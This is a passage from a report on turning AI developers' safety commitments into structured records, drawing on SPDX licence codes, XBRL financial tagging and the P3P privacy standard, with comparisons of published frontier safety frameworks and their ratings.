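SPDX had defined `GPL-2.0` as version 2 only and `GPL-2.0+` as version 2 or later. But many people wrote `GPL-2.0` whenever they found the text of version 2, as Lovejoy acknowledged. In December 2017, SPDX replaced the two codes with `GPL-2.0-only` and `GPL-2.0-or-later`.

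SPDX adopted two codes, although one contributor, David Wheeler, argued for a third in a discussion preserved in SPDX's *Legal Team/or-later-vs-unclear-disambiguation*. The third code would mean that version 2 applies and that it's unknown whether later versions do. Software can easily find the licence text but often can't determine whether later versions apply, and people won't pay to find out if they don't need the answer. Without a third code, Wheeler predicted, tools would report `GPL-2.0-only` in unclear cases, and the original problem would come back.

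The change also caused problems for people who had used the old codes correctly. Those codes remain valid, but SPDX asks everyone to stop using them, and other software has to add support for the new ones. In *Issue*, on the forum for the Linux packaging system Snap, Daniel told a user to keep writing `GPL-3.0+` because Snap supported only the older identifiers.

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar cause. If somebody had given the cybersecurity row of its framework a single code in April 2025, OpenAI and its critics could have used that code for ten months while disagreeing about whether it included long-range autonomy. A code removes only the ambiguities that somebody has already noticed. Wheeler's argument is also a good reason to keep "unclear" as a permitted value.

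### How often the labels are wrong

Wolter and colleagues compared the licences that 1,000 GitHub projects declared with the licences in their code. They used two scanning programs, and even the combination that found the fewest problems counted 420 projects (42%) with a mismatch. About ten percent of the sample declared a permissive licence but contained copyleft code, which is the most dangerous mismatch for a company. The scanners raise false alarms, so 42% may be too high. When the researchers looked at five of the most popular projects on GitHub, many of the apparent conflicts turned out to be harmless.

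One hidden licence can affect a lot of people. In 2021, developers discovered that mimemagic, a small library labelled as MIT-licensed, included GPL-licensed material. The web framework Ruby on Rails depended on mimemagic, and the problem reached an estimated 577,000 software repositories.

Package registries, where programmers download ready-made components, have similar trouble. *An Empirical Analysis of the Python Package Index (PyPI)* (2019) found one package that declared nine licence categories, including both "Freeware" and "MIT License", and more than 70,000 that declared none. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found gaps even in the component lists that GitHub generates automatically, where the licence field was far more likely to be empty if a component's exact version was missing. A safety record that didn't give a version would be just as hard to match to a text.

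The labels are much less reliable for AI. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence at all. Where there is a label, there is often nothing behind it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, took models, datasets and applications with permissive labels and checked whether they included the licence text, as those licences require:

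| | Number checked | With full licence text |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% |

Big organisations did no better. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent ones, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. The difference between the two sites probably comes from their design. GitHub users expect a licence file in every project, whereas on Hugging Face the licence is mostly an entry on a description page, and people fill it in without adding the licence text. A company that published safety records separately from its framework might likewise leave out the framework's text, so each record should include the exact wording it summarises.

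Labels also change as material passes from one developer to the next. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 364,917 datasets, 1.6 million models and 136,375 software repositories. In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence imposed.

A follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. One popular language model carries a permissive label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. These findings don't prove that anyone broke the law, because courts haven't settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained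 on it. The study also covers only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

In the follow-up, only 4.2% of the steps from model to application kept an AI licence that restricts behaviour, for example by forbidding surveillance or medical decision-making. Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. This is worrying for safety commitments because they resemble the restrictive licences, being unusual, demanding and difficult for ordinary software to check.

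Inaccurate codes can still be useful. Researchers have used them to compare licensing across more than 33 million packages in five registries, which nobody could do by reading the licences. Software can also analyse the terms. A prototype in the 2025 study encodes almost 200 licence clauses as permissions, duties and prohibitions, and the researchers reported that it could solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. The codes also made it possible to count most of the errors described above.

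### Tags for company accounts

XBRL, the eXtensible Business Reporting Language, is closer to what safety commitments need because it handles content that differs from company to company. Each figure in the accounts is labelled with its period, its unit and a tag for the concept it reports, taken from a shared dictionary called a taxonomy.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring XBRL from the largest companies in 2009 and extended the rule to the rest by 2011. It later moved to a format that puts the tags inside the document people read, so companies no longer submit a separate file that might not match it. The European Union requires the same format for listed companies' annual reports.

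*Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny and colleagues, 2010) examined about 400 early filings and found errors in a quarter of them. Some companies had entered a figure with the wrong sign because they misunderstood whether a tag expected a debit or a credit. *XBRL Mandate: Thousands of Filing Errors and So What?* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013) found that errors per filing fell as companies gained experience. Arithmetic makes sign errors easy to catch, since the parts of a balance sheet have to sum to the total. Safety commitments have no equivalent total, so if a developer coded an "aims to" as a "must", somebody would have to compare the record with the prose to find the mistake.

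A bigger problem is extensions, the tags that the SEC lets a company create when the taxonomy has nothing suitable. If one retailer uses the standard tag for revenue and another creates `TotalStoreAndOnlineSales`, a person can see that the two figures are comparable, but a program searching for the standard tag finds only the first.

Many extensions were unnecessary. In *Flex or Break?* (2011), Debreceny and colleagues studied extensions in early filings and found that 40% duplicated an existing tag. Another 21% combined or split existing tags. About 30% were new concepts, many of them only variants of standard ones. Searching a taxonomy of thousands of tags is tedious and making a new one is quick, so these figures don't show that companies were trying to hide anything.

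*Effects of the SEC's XBRL Mandate on Financial Reporting Comparability* (Dhole and colleagues, 2015) found that American companies' accounts became less comparable, at least at first, after the XBRL rule took effect. It connected the decline with extensions, though other changes in those years could have contributed. However, *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag those numbers in detail. If safety records worked the same way, having to fill in a threshold field might lead some developers to write a more definite threshold.

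The EU tried to limit the damage from extensions with a rule called anchoring. A company that creates a tag generally has to link it to the standard tag with the closest wider meaning. AI developers could do this with their thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons involves helping "novices", and Microsoft's 2025 framework had one for helping "medium-skilled" people. With anchoring, the records might look like this:

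```
openai:novice-help            narrower than   non-expert-help
microsoft:medium-skilled-help narrower than   non-expert-help
```

A program could then report that both companies have a threshold for help to non-experts and that their definitions differ, but it couldn't determine which is stricter. Anchoring also requires someone to have defined the wider category. For company accounts, the accounting profession had spent decades defining such categories before XBRL existed.

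### What safety commitments lack

Nearly all existing safety commitments would fail SPDX's admission rules, which call for texts that significant projects already use and that have stopped changing. Common software licences met both conditions before SPDX existed, because developers had been copying the same few for years. AI developers, however, each write their own commitments, and some revise them often.

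Every promise would therefore need something like a `LicenseRef-` code. A journalist or an auditor could then cite an exact version of a promise. But if twelve developers each used their own private codes, their promises would be no easier to compare than they are now.

Shared codes would also save less reading for AI safety commitments than for software licences. SPDX codes are worth the trouble because there are millions of software projects, whereas Zhu sorted 710 commitments from developers' frameworks without any shared codes. At this scale, the case for codes has to rest more on precision and on making companies choose a meaning than on saving time.

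The companies that signed the Seoul commitments all agreed to the same wording, and so did those that signed the EU's code of practice. Each clause could easily be given a code, but people would learn little from the codes because all the signatories of a document have made the same promises. People want to compare companies where they differ, such as on thresholds and safeguards, and the companies have no common text for those areas.

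### A library of standard clauses

Somebody would first have to write that text. A clause library would contain a small number of standard promises, each with a fixed wording, a code and a version number. This invented entry covers the promise to hold back a release:

```
HOLD-RELEASE-1.0
[Developer] will not release a model that reaches [threshold]
until [safeguards] are in place and [decider] has confirmed
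this in a published statement.
```

Two developers could adopt `HOLD-RELEASE-1.0` and promise very different things, because most of the clause's meaning is in the blanks for the threshold and the safeguards. SPDX lets the copyright holder's name vary because it doesn't change what the licence means. The library would treat the clause's wording as SPDX does, but each blank would need its own list of defined values, with anchored extensions for anything the list lacks, as in XBRL.

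The rules for versions could draw on the GPL's history. A developer that adopts version 1.0 of a clause shouldn't be bound by a version 1.1 it has never seen, so a code should always mean "this version only". The body in charge should never edit a published clause. It should issue a new version and keep the old one available, as SPDX does with its old codes.

The library would also need variants that differ in firmness, because a company that only "aims to" hold back a release won't adopt a clause with "will not". If the library left out the weaker variants, developers would probably write private clauses instead, and the library would no longer allow the comparison it was built for.

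Running the library would be harder than running SPDX. When SPDX lists a licence, hardly anyone gains or loses by it. A ruling that one company's threshold is equivalent to a rival's, or that an extension is unnecessary, could embarrass a company in front of regulators and customers. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have the expertise, but its founders would be ruling on their own promises. Outsiders would need real votes, and SPDX's rule that any objection sends a decision to open discussion seems worth copying.

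Developers might not use the clauses. A programmer who picks the MIT licence avoids paying a lawyer and gets a text that users already trust. AI developers already have lawyers, and some developers probably like the freedom of using their own wording. American companies adopted XBRL because the SEC required it, and a clause library would probably need similar pressure from a regulator or from customers large enough to insist on it in their contracts.

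## Comparing developers from their published frameworks

AI developers word their safety commitments so differently that anyone comparing them has to read each framework and build the comparison by hand. Several groups have done this, and they disagree even on whether Meta does better or worse than Google DeepMind. A structured vocabulary would remove some causes of that disagreement, but probably not the biggest one.

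### What a list of topics leaves open

The simplest method is to list what each framework covers. METR sorted the twelve published frameworks under nine common elements, quoted the relevant passages side by side, and counted how many developers have each element:

| Element | Developers, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 |
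| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

This makes gaps easy to see. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, for example, have no capability thresholds by METR's count. But an element counts as present however little the developer wrote about it. METR lists both Amazon and xAI as having security for their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amazon describes its security over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". The nonprofit SaferAI gave Amazon 74% and xAI zero on this point when it scored the frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers’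 Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Developers can also make quite different promises about the same topic. METR's quotations on biological weapons, which date from 2025, include these thresholds:

| Developer | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | create or obtain a weapon and use it | not stated |
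| OpenAI | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | create a known threat | tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | people with low to medium resources | cause additional harm at "severe scale" | a baseline without generative AI |
| G42 | someone with only introductory biology experience | develop a biological weapon | not stated |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same person, while Google DeepMind describes that person's resources but not their skill. A trained biologist with little money would therefore fit Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's definition of a novice. A shared vocabulary would need separate fields for skill and resources so that coders don't have to guess how one converts into the other.

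### Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

SaferAI's researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, making 780 judgements, and published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement with each one. They wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation for just over 100 pages of frameworks.

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

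- **Risk identification:** how the developer finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that
- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards against misuse, protection against models that escape control, and checks that all of these keep working
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the public finds out

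A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the point, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for excellent detail, and 100% for fulfilling the criterion to the highest possible standard. Discretionary language such as "may consider" lowers the score. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

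| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
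| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | *16%* | *17%* | *21%* | *20%* | *18%* |
| *Peer ceiling* | *47%* | *39%* | *54%* | *75%* | *54%* |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best existing provision on every criterion. SaferAI took the highest score any developer got on each criterion and then applied the usual weights:

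```
overall score = sum of (weight × the developer's score on the criterion)
peer ceiling  = sum of (weight × the best score any developer got on it)
```

The ceiling of 54% is three times the median, so a typical developer could improve a lot by copying from its peers. The gap is widest in governance, probably because companies can borrow board committees and internal audits from banking, but most haven't done so. In risk analysis, even the ceiling is 39%, which may mean nobody has worked out good methods yet.

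The 54% may be a bit optimistic, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considered the leaders in AI capabilities. Companies with weaker models may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which would make it easier for them to publish an ambitious framework. It's also unclear whether a provision that suits one company would work at another.

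SaferAI is open about other weaknesses. Its researchers scored whether a framework includes a process, not how good the process is. A developer could score well for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also assumed developers would keep their promises, although xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results it had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

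Structured records would turn some of the 780 judgements into lookups. One criterion is how often a developer tests its models. Anthropic got 100% because its 2025 policy set both a time interval and a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) as triggers for testing. Naver got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven developers got 10% or less. A program could sort the time intervals, but it couldn't rank Naver's sixfold increase against Anthropic's fourfold increase, because performance and effective compute are different quantities.

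Records would also separate details that a single percentage combines. Four developers, including OpenAI and xAI, share the top score of 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI received it for promising to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold, a firm commitment that doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI received it for saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That does seem to cover withdrawal, but xAI only said it might do it. A record would show both differences in its firmness and action fields. METR seems to have read xAI's framework differently, because it left xAI off its list of developers with conditions for halting development.

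Other judgements, such as the 90% that OpenAI got for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities, would still need an expert.

### Why raters disagree about Meta

SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind. But Meta ranked below Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch, a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman tracks what AI companies do about safety, and in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

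| Rater | What it rated | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | safety practices overall | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute | frameworks | C | C- |
| Future of Life Institute | safety practices overall | C | D+ |

None of these raters treats the scores as precise. Stein-Perlman (2025) called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When a reader of his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked why the site had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them, he answered that they were much better than nothing.

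Investors have the same problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of only 0.61 between the ratings of five prominent agencies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** the raters look at different things, as when only one of them counts lobbying.
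- **Measurement:** they look at the same thing in different ways, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- **Weight:** they agree on the facts but not on how much each one matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Those figures probably don't apply to safety frameworks, because everyone who rates a framework starts from the same public document. But the three categories help explain why the raters disagree about Meta.

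SaferAI's ranking of Google DeepMind and Meta depends on how it weights its four dimensions, and reasonable people could choose different weights. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 21.8% to 21.0%. But different weights can't explain the gap at AI Lab Watch, because Meta scores at least 15% in every SaferAI dimension and no weighting could lower its total to the 5% that AI Lab Watch gives it.

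Most of that gap probably exists because the raters assessed different material. SaferAI read only the frameworks, where Meta describes threat scenarios in detail and Google DeepMind often uses phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also count evidence such as published safety research and the reports released with new models, so Meta can have a relatively explicit framework and still score badly on safety overall.

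The Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks are a closer comparison. The institute used SaferAI's four dimensions and much of its evidence, but left the grading to a panel of seven experts, not all of whom graded every subject. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel put Google DeepMind slightly ahead, but the averages don't show whether the experts read the frameworks differently or only weighted their parts differently. The companies had also updated their frameworks in the meantime, so the panel and SaferAI were partly grading different texts.

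Even here, the scope differed slightly. The institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for their safety frameworks, although neither company has published one. It said their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Mistral has no framework either and got an F. A database of records would have no entries for any of the three companies.

A structured vocabulary would mainly help with measurement. If Meta had to choose between "must" and "may" for each promise, raters could no longer disagree about which one it meant, though they could still disagree about whether the promise is a good one. Raters would also still decide for themselves whether to value published research or give security more weight than governance. At best, they could state which fields they used and how they weighted them, so that others could recalculate the ranking with different weights.

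A shared vocabulary might also reduce a bias that Berg and colleagues call the rater effect, in which a rater's overall view of a company influences the scores they give it in specific categories. An expert who distrusts Meta might read a vague sentence from Meta more harshly than the same sentence from Anthropic. Raters could score individual records with the company's name removed, which is hard to do with a framework that names the company's committees and products throughout.

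Developers could share a format for stating their commitments even if raters continue to disagree about how good those commitments are. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. Berg's *Aggregate Confusion* (2025) argues that standard disclosures by companies are beneficial, but that regulating how people interpret them may hinder innovation. It also points out that ESG ratings will always diverge because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome to predict. Safety ratings have the same problem, since raters can't wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right.

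Existing comparison tables save readers little work. In a table from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute set five companies' frameworks beside the relevant measures in the EU's code of practice. Each cell is a dense paragraph, and several mix what the company promises in its framework with what it did for its latest model. A reader who wants to compare safeguards against misuse still has to interpret five paragraphs.

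### Thresholds that depend on competitors

Developers often promise to act when a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help to somebody dangerous. How much help a model gives depends on what that person could have done without it, and developers use different baselines.

OpenAI's baseline for biological weapons is the set of tools available in 2021, so it stays the same whatever other companies release. The baseline in Meta's 2025 framework changed as other models were released, because its threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a threat scenario. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model wouldn't meet the threshold.

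An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of novices could make a known biological threat without AI, and a model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by ten percentage points. Companies then release three models, each somewhat better than the last:

| Release | Success with the best tools already available | Success with the new model | Gain over the fixed 5% | Gain over what is available |
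|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Second | 12% | 19% | 14 points | 7 points |
| Third | 19% | 26% | 21 points | 7 points |

The second and third models cross the threshold if the baseline is fixed, but no model crosses it if the baseline moves. Every company could then follow the exact wording of its commitment throughout, even though novices are now five times as likely to succeed.

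One reasonable argument for moving baselines is that if dangerous help is already widely available, holding back one more model hurts the developer a lot and protects hardly anyone. According to SaferAI, the Frontier Model Forum has also argued that static thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The objection is that each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so standards across the industry could fall without any single company lowering its own by much.

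Fixed baselines also become less practical over time. Testing people who have only the tools of 2021 gets harder, and almost any new model will look like a big improvement on those tools.

Competitors' conduct can also affect what a developer does after a commitment is triggered. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". OpenAI also has an exception based on a rival's conduct. Google DeepMind's framework combines several approaches. Its weapons threshold uses a baseline without generative AI, but SaferAI notes that the company also assesses its critical levels relative to "widely available" models and, since version 3.0, has allowed risk relative to competitors to influence release decisions.

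A developer can avoid the comparison by stating an absolute limit on harm, which a rival's release can't change. xAI set one for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. However, neither xAI nor any other developer in the study said how likely such an outcome would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.

A trigger field with the value "significant help to novices" would make all these promises look alike. The record therefore needs a separate field for the baseline, with values such as "tools of a stated year", "no generative AI", "widely available tools" and "competitors' models". This would be one of the most useful parts of the vocabulary, because readers easily miss a word like "uniquely", which can decide whether a promise ever takes effect.

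### Letting language models read the prose

Persuading twelve companies to adopt a shared format might seem pointless, because anyone can give a language model their frameworks and ask for a table with whatever columns they like.

Privacy researchers tried to extract commitments from prose long before models were as capable as they are now. In 2016, Wilson and colleagues published OPP-115, a collection of 115 website privacy policies in which law students marked about 23,000 statements on what the sites do with personal data. Three students read each policy so researchers could see where they disagreed. A year earlier, Reidenberg and colleagues had given a small set of policies from shopping, news and entertainment sites to privacy experts, graduate students and ordinary internet users. The three groups mostly agreed on what some statements about collecting and deleting data meant, but they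 disagreed about others, especially those on sharing data. The experts also disagreed among themselves, so expertise alone didn't settle what the policies meant.

The most relevant test for safety frameworks comes from Zhu, who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to help code the 710 commitments. The model compared the old and new versions of each commitment and judged whether it had changed in a way that matters, whether the change made it stronger or weaker, and whether the developer's own account of the revision disclosed it. Zhu then ran the same model three more times without showing it the earlier answers, and gave a sample of fifty commitments to two other Claude models.

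Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)
```

Correcting for chance makes a big difference when nearly all the answers are the same. In one check on 249 disputed commitments, a fresh run agreed with Zhu on 93% of the decisions about whether a change mattered. But about 93% of those changes mattered, so two coders choosing at random in that proportion would agree about 87% of the time. The observed disagreement was 7% and the expected disagreement was about 13%, which gives an alpha of about 0.46, close to Zhu's exact figure of 0.43.

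| Judgement | Repeat runs of the same model, compared with each other | Two other Claude models, compared with Zhu's final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the commitment change in a way that matters? | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Is it the same, stronger, weaker, gone, moved or new? | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the developer's account identify the change? | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

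Agreement is very good in the first two rows. Coders usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and the last row is below that for the two other models. Most disagreements in that row were about whether an account had fully identified a change or only pointed to the right general area.

The objection is at least half right, because models can now do most of the labour of comparing frameworks, and nobody needs a new format just to save reading time. But these results call for some caution. All the models came from one company, whose own framework was among the documents. No person besides Zhu coded anything, so the models could share a mistake without anyone noticing. Zhu checked 2,130 quoted passages against the documents, but that only shows the quotations were real.

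The repeat runs also started from a finished list of commitments, so they didn't test whether a model would divide a framework into the same commitments each time. Dividing the framework is the first step in writing a record and one of the trickiest.

Along with the prose, the models had a codebook that defined a commitment, ranked verbs from "must" down to "recommend", and listed the kinds of change that matter. Zhu had to settle six further questions after the first run. Under one new rule, a list introduced by "including" sets the scope of a promise, while a list introduced by "such as" only gives examples. A codebook like this is already much of a structured vocabulary, but an outsider wrote it and the developers never agreed to it.

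### Misreadings and ambiguous text

Some disagreements between readers come from mistakes. If a model recorded xAI's "may temporarily fully shut down" as a firm promise, anyone could correct it by pointing to the word "may". Mistakes like this become rarer as models improve, and comparing several models' answers should catch many of the rest.

In other cases, the text supports two answers. OpenAI's cybersecurity clause is the best example, because the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether long-range autonomy was part of the trigger. A careful model could identify both readings and the one that better fits the wording, but it couldn't determine which one OpenAI intended, because that information isn't in the document.

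Vague text also makes commitments hard to check. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate", so readers could agree on what the sentence says and still not know whether Meta had kept the promise. Most thresholds are similarly vague. SaferAI gave eight of the twelve developers 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and found that none had set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

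High agreement between models can also hide ambiguity. The models all counted plain statements of practice as firm commitments because Zhu's codebook required it, so their agreement doesn't show how firmly the developers meant those statements. A comparison still needs some consistent rule, but if an outsider chooses it, developers can always reply that they meant something else.

Models might be most useful for writing first drafts of the records. Several models could fill in the fields for each promise, and any field where their answers still differed after a check for mistakes would be marked "unclear". The developer would then get a short list of questions about its document, such as whether autonomy is part of the cybersecurity trigger. The developer could still refuse to answer, but answering would take perhaps a few days, so it could no longer reasonably object that structured records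 are too much work.

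## Declarations that software acts on: the P3P privacy standard

Comparing developers' records has no direct consequences for them, but software could also act on the records, for example by excluding a model from a government tender if its developer hasn't promised outside testing. The closest precedent is the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard for machine-readable privacy policies. The consortium that sets technical standards for the web presented P3P as an industry-wide agreement when it published the standard (W3C, 2002). Microsoft's Internet Explorer used P3P to decide which websites could store data on people's computers, and thousands of sites sent it declarations that were wrong or meaningless.

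### From a full policy to thirteen codes

In *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped design P3P, cited an estimate that the average person would spend 244 hours a year reading the privacy policies of the websites they visit, even if they read each policy only once a year. P3P was meant to let the browser read the policies instead. A company would translate its privacy policy into XML, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can find it. The browser would then compare the policy with its user's preferences.

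*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) describes the format. A full policy names the company and contains one or more "statements", each of which links some data to the company's purposes, the recipients and how long the company keeps the data. The company chooses from fixed lists of 17 kinds of data, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five retention rules.

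One sample policy in the specification has two statements. In the first, a company uses people's preferences and the pages they visit to run and improve its site and to tailor content without identifying anyone. It keeps this data indefinitely. In the second, the company uses a visitor's first name, preferences and ID to make decisions about that person, such as which products to recommend. Part of the second statement looks like this:

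```
<PURPOSE><individual-decision required="opt-out"/></PURPOSE>
<RETENTION><stated-purpose/></RETENTION>
```

The visitor can opt out, and the company keeps the data only as long as the purpose requires.

Fetching the full policy took time, so P3P also had a compact version, which a site could send along with a cookie (a small file that lets the site recognise a returning visitor). The sample policy shrinks to thirteen codes, or "tokens":

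```
NON DSP ADM DEV PSD IVDo OUR IND STP PHY PRE NAV UNI
```

| Token | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NON | access | people can't see the data the company holds on them |
| DSP | disputes | the company offers a way to settle privacy disputes |
| ADM | purpose | running the website |
| DEV | purpose | research and development |
| PSD | purpose | tailoring content to visitors without identifying them |
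| IVDo | purpose | making decisions about identified visitors, who can opt out (the "o") |
| OUR | recipient | only the company and its agents |
| IND | retention | no time limit |
| STP | retention | only as long as the purpose requires |
| PHY | data | name, address or phone number |
| PRE | data | tastes and interests |
| NAV | data | pages visited |
| UNI | data | login names and other identifiers |

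The compact version loses the grouping. It contains both IND and STP, so a browser can't determine which data the company keeps indefinitely, and one designed to be cautious would have to treat people's names as part of that data. The 2006 version of P3P added brackets to keep the groups apart, but W3C never finalised that version and Internet Explorer didn't support the change. A summary of a safety framework could have the same problem if it listed a developer's safeguards and exceptions without showing which exception applies to which safeguard.

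### How a made-up code got past the filter

Internet Explorer's default setting was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site a person is visiting, often an advertiser. It blocked them if they had no compact policy or if the policy was "unsatisfactory", meaning that the company used identifying information without letting people opt in or out.

The browser only looked for combinations of tokens that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It didn't check whether the tokens were real or whether any required ones were missing. Amazon's compact policy in 2010 was the single token `AMZN`, which isn't in the standard. It passed for the following reasons:

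1. P3P requires software to treat an unknown token as if it were absent, so Amazon's policy was in effect empty.
2. Companies declare what they do, so a missing token implies that the company doesn't do that thing.
3. An empty policy therefore amounted to a claim that Amazon collected nothing, and the browser had no reason to block the cookie.

Facebook's compact policy in 2009 was the token `HONK`. It later replaced this with an English sentence, "Facebook does not have a P3P policy", followed by a link to an explanation. Internet Explorer treated the words as unknown tokens and accepted the cookie. Cranor thought that an accurate compact policy would probably have led the browser to block Facebook's third-party cookies, because Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking and because the compact format might have overstated how it used people's data.

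### Adoption and errors

P3P never became common outside popular websites and companies that relied on third-party cookies. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, checked the same lists of sites in 2003 and 2006 for full policies:

| Websites | With P3P in 2003 | With P3P in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 2% | 32% |
| News | 9% | 14% |
| Children's sites | 3% | 6% |
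| Online shops | 13% | 13% |
| A list of the most popular sites | 31% | 25% |
| All ten lists combined | 10% | 14% |

The jump among government sites probably came from a 2002 law that required federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies. Adoption fell on the list of the most popular sites, where no such law applied.

The researchers also ran 14,720 full policies through a validator, and 73% had syntax errors. Most of these were harmless, such as a reference to a draft version of the standard. Only 9% had an error serious enough to stop software from evaluating the policy.

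The most important errors were in policies that software could read. When the researchers compared P3P policies with the prose policies of 21 popular sites, they found conflicts at all 21. Eleven sites said in prose that they shared data with third parties but left this out of their P3P policies. Wachovia, a bank where people could open accounts online, declared in P3P that it collected no contact information. The bank said in its prose policy that it had no P3P policy, and its customer service department repeated this when the researchers asked. At seven sites, software on a medium privacy setting would have warned users about the practices in the prose policy but not about those in the P3P version.

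P3P did make some companies disclose more. Twelve of the 21 sites disclosed how long they kept data only in P3P, not in prose, because the format required an answer. Many of the answers were unreliable, though. Eleven sites chose a retention rule that required them to publish a timetable for deleting data, and none of them had published one.

Compact policies were worse. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected them from 33,139 sites and wrote a program to look for invalid tokens, missing tokens and contradictions. It found errors at 11,176 sites, about a third. The researchers then worked out which policies Internet Explorer's default setting would consider unsatisfactory:

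| Compact policies | Sites | Unsatisfactory | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected error | 21,963 | 118 | 99.5% |
| At least one error | 11,176 | 263 | 97.6% |

The filter accepted nearly every declaration, whether or not it made sense, so in practice it mainly separated sites that sent a compact policy from sites that sent none.

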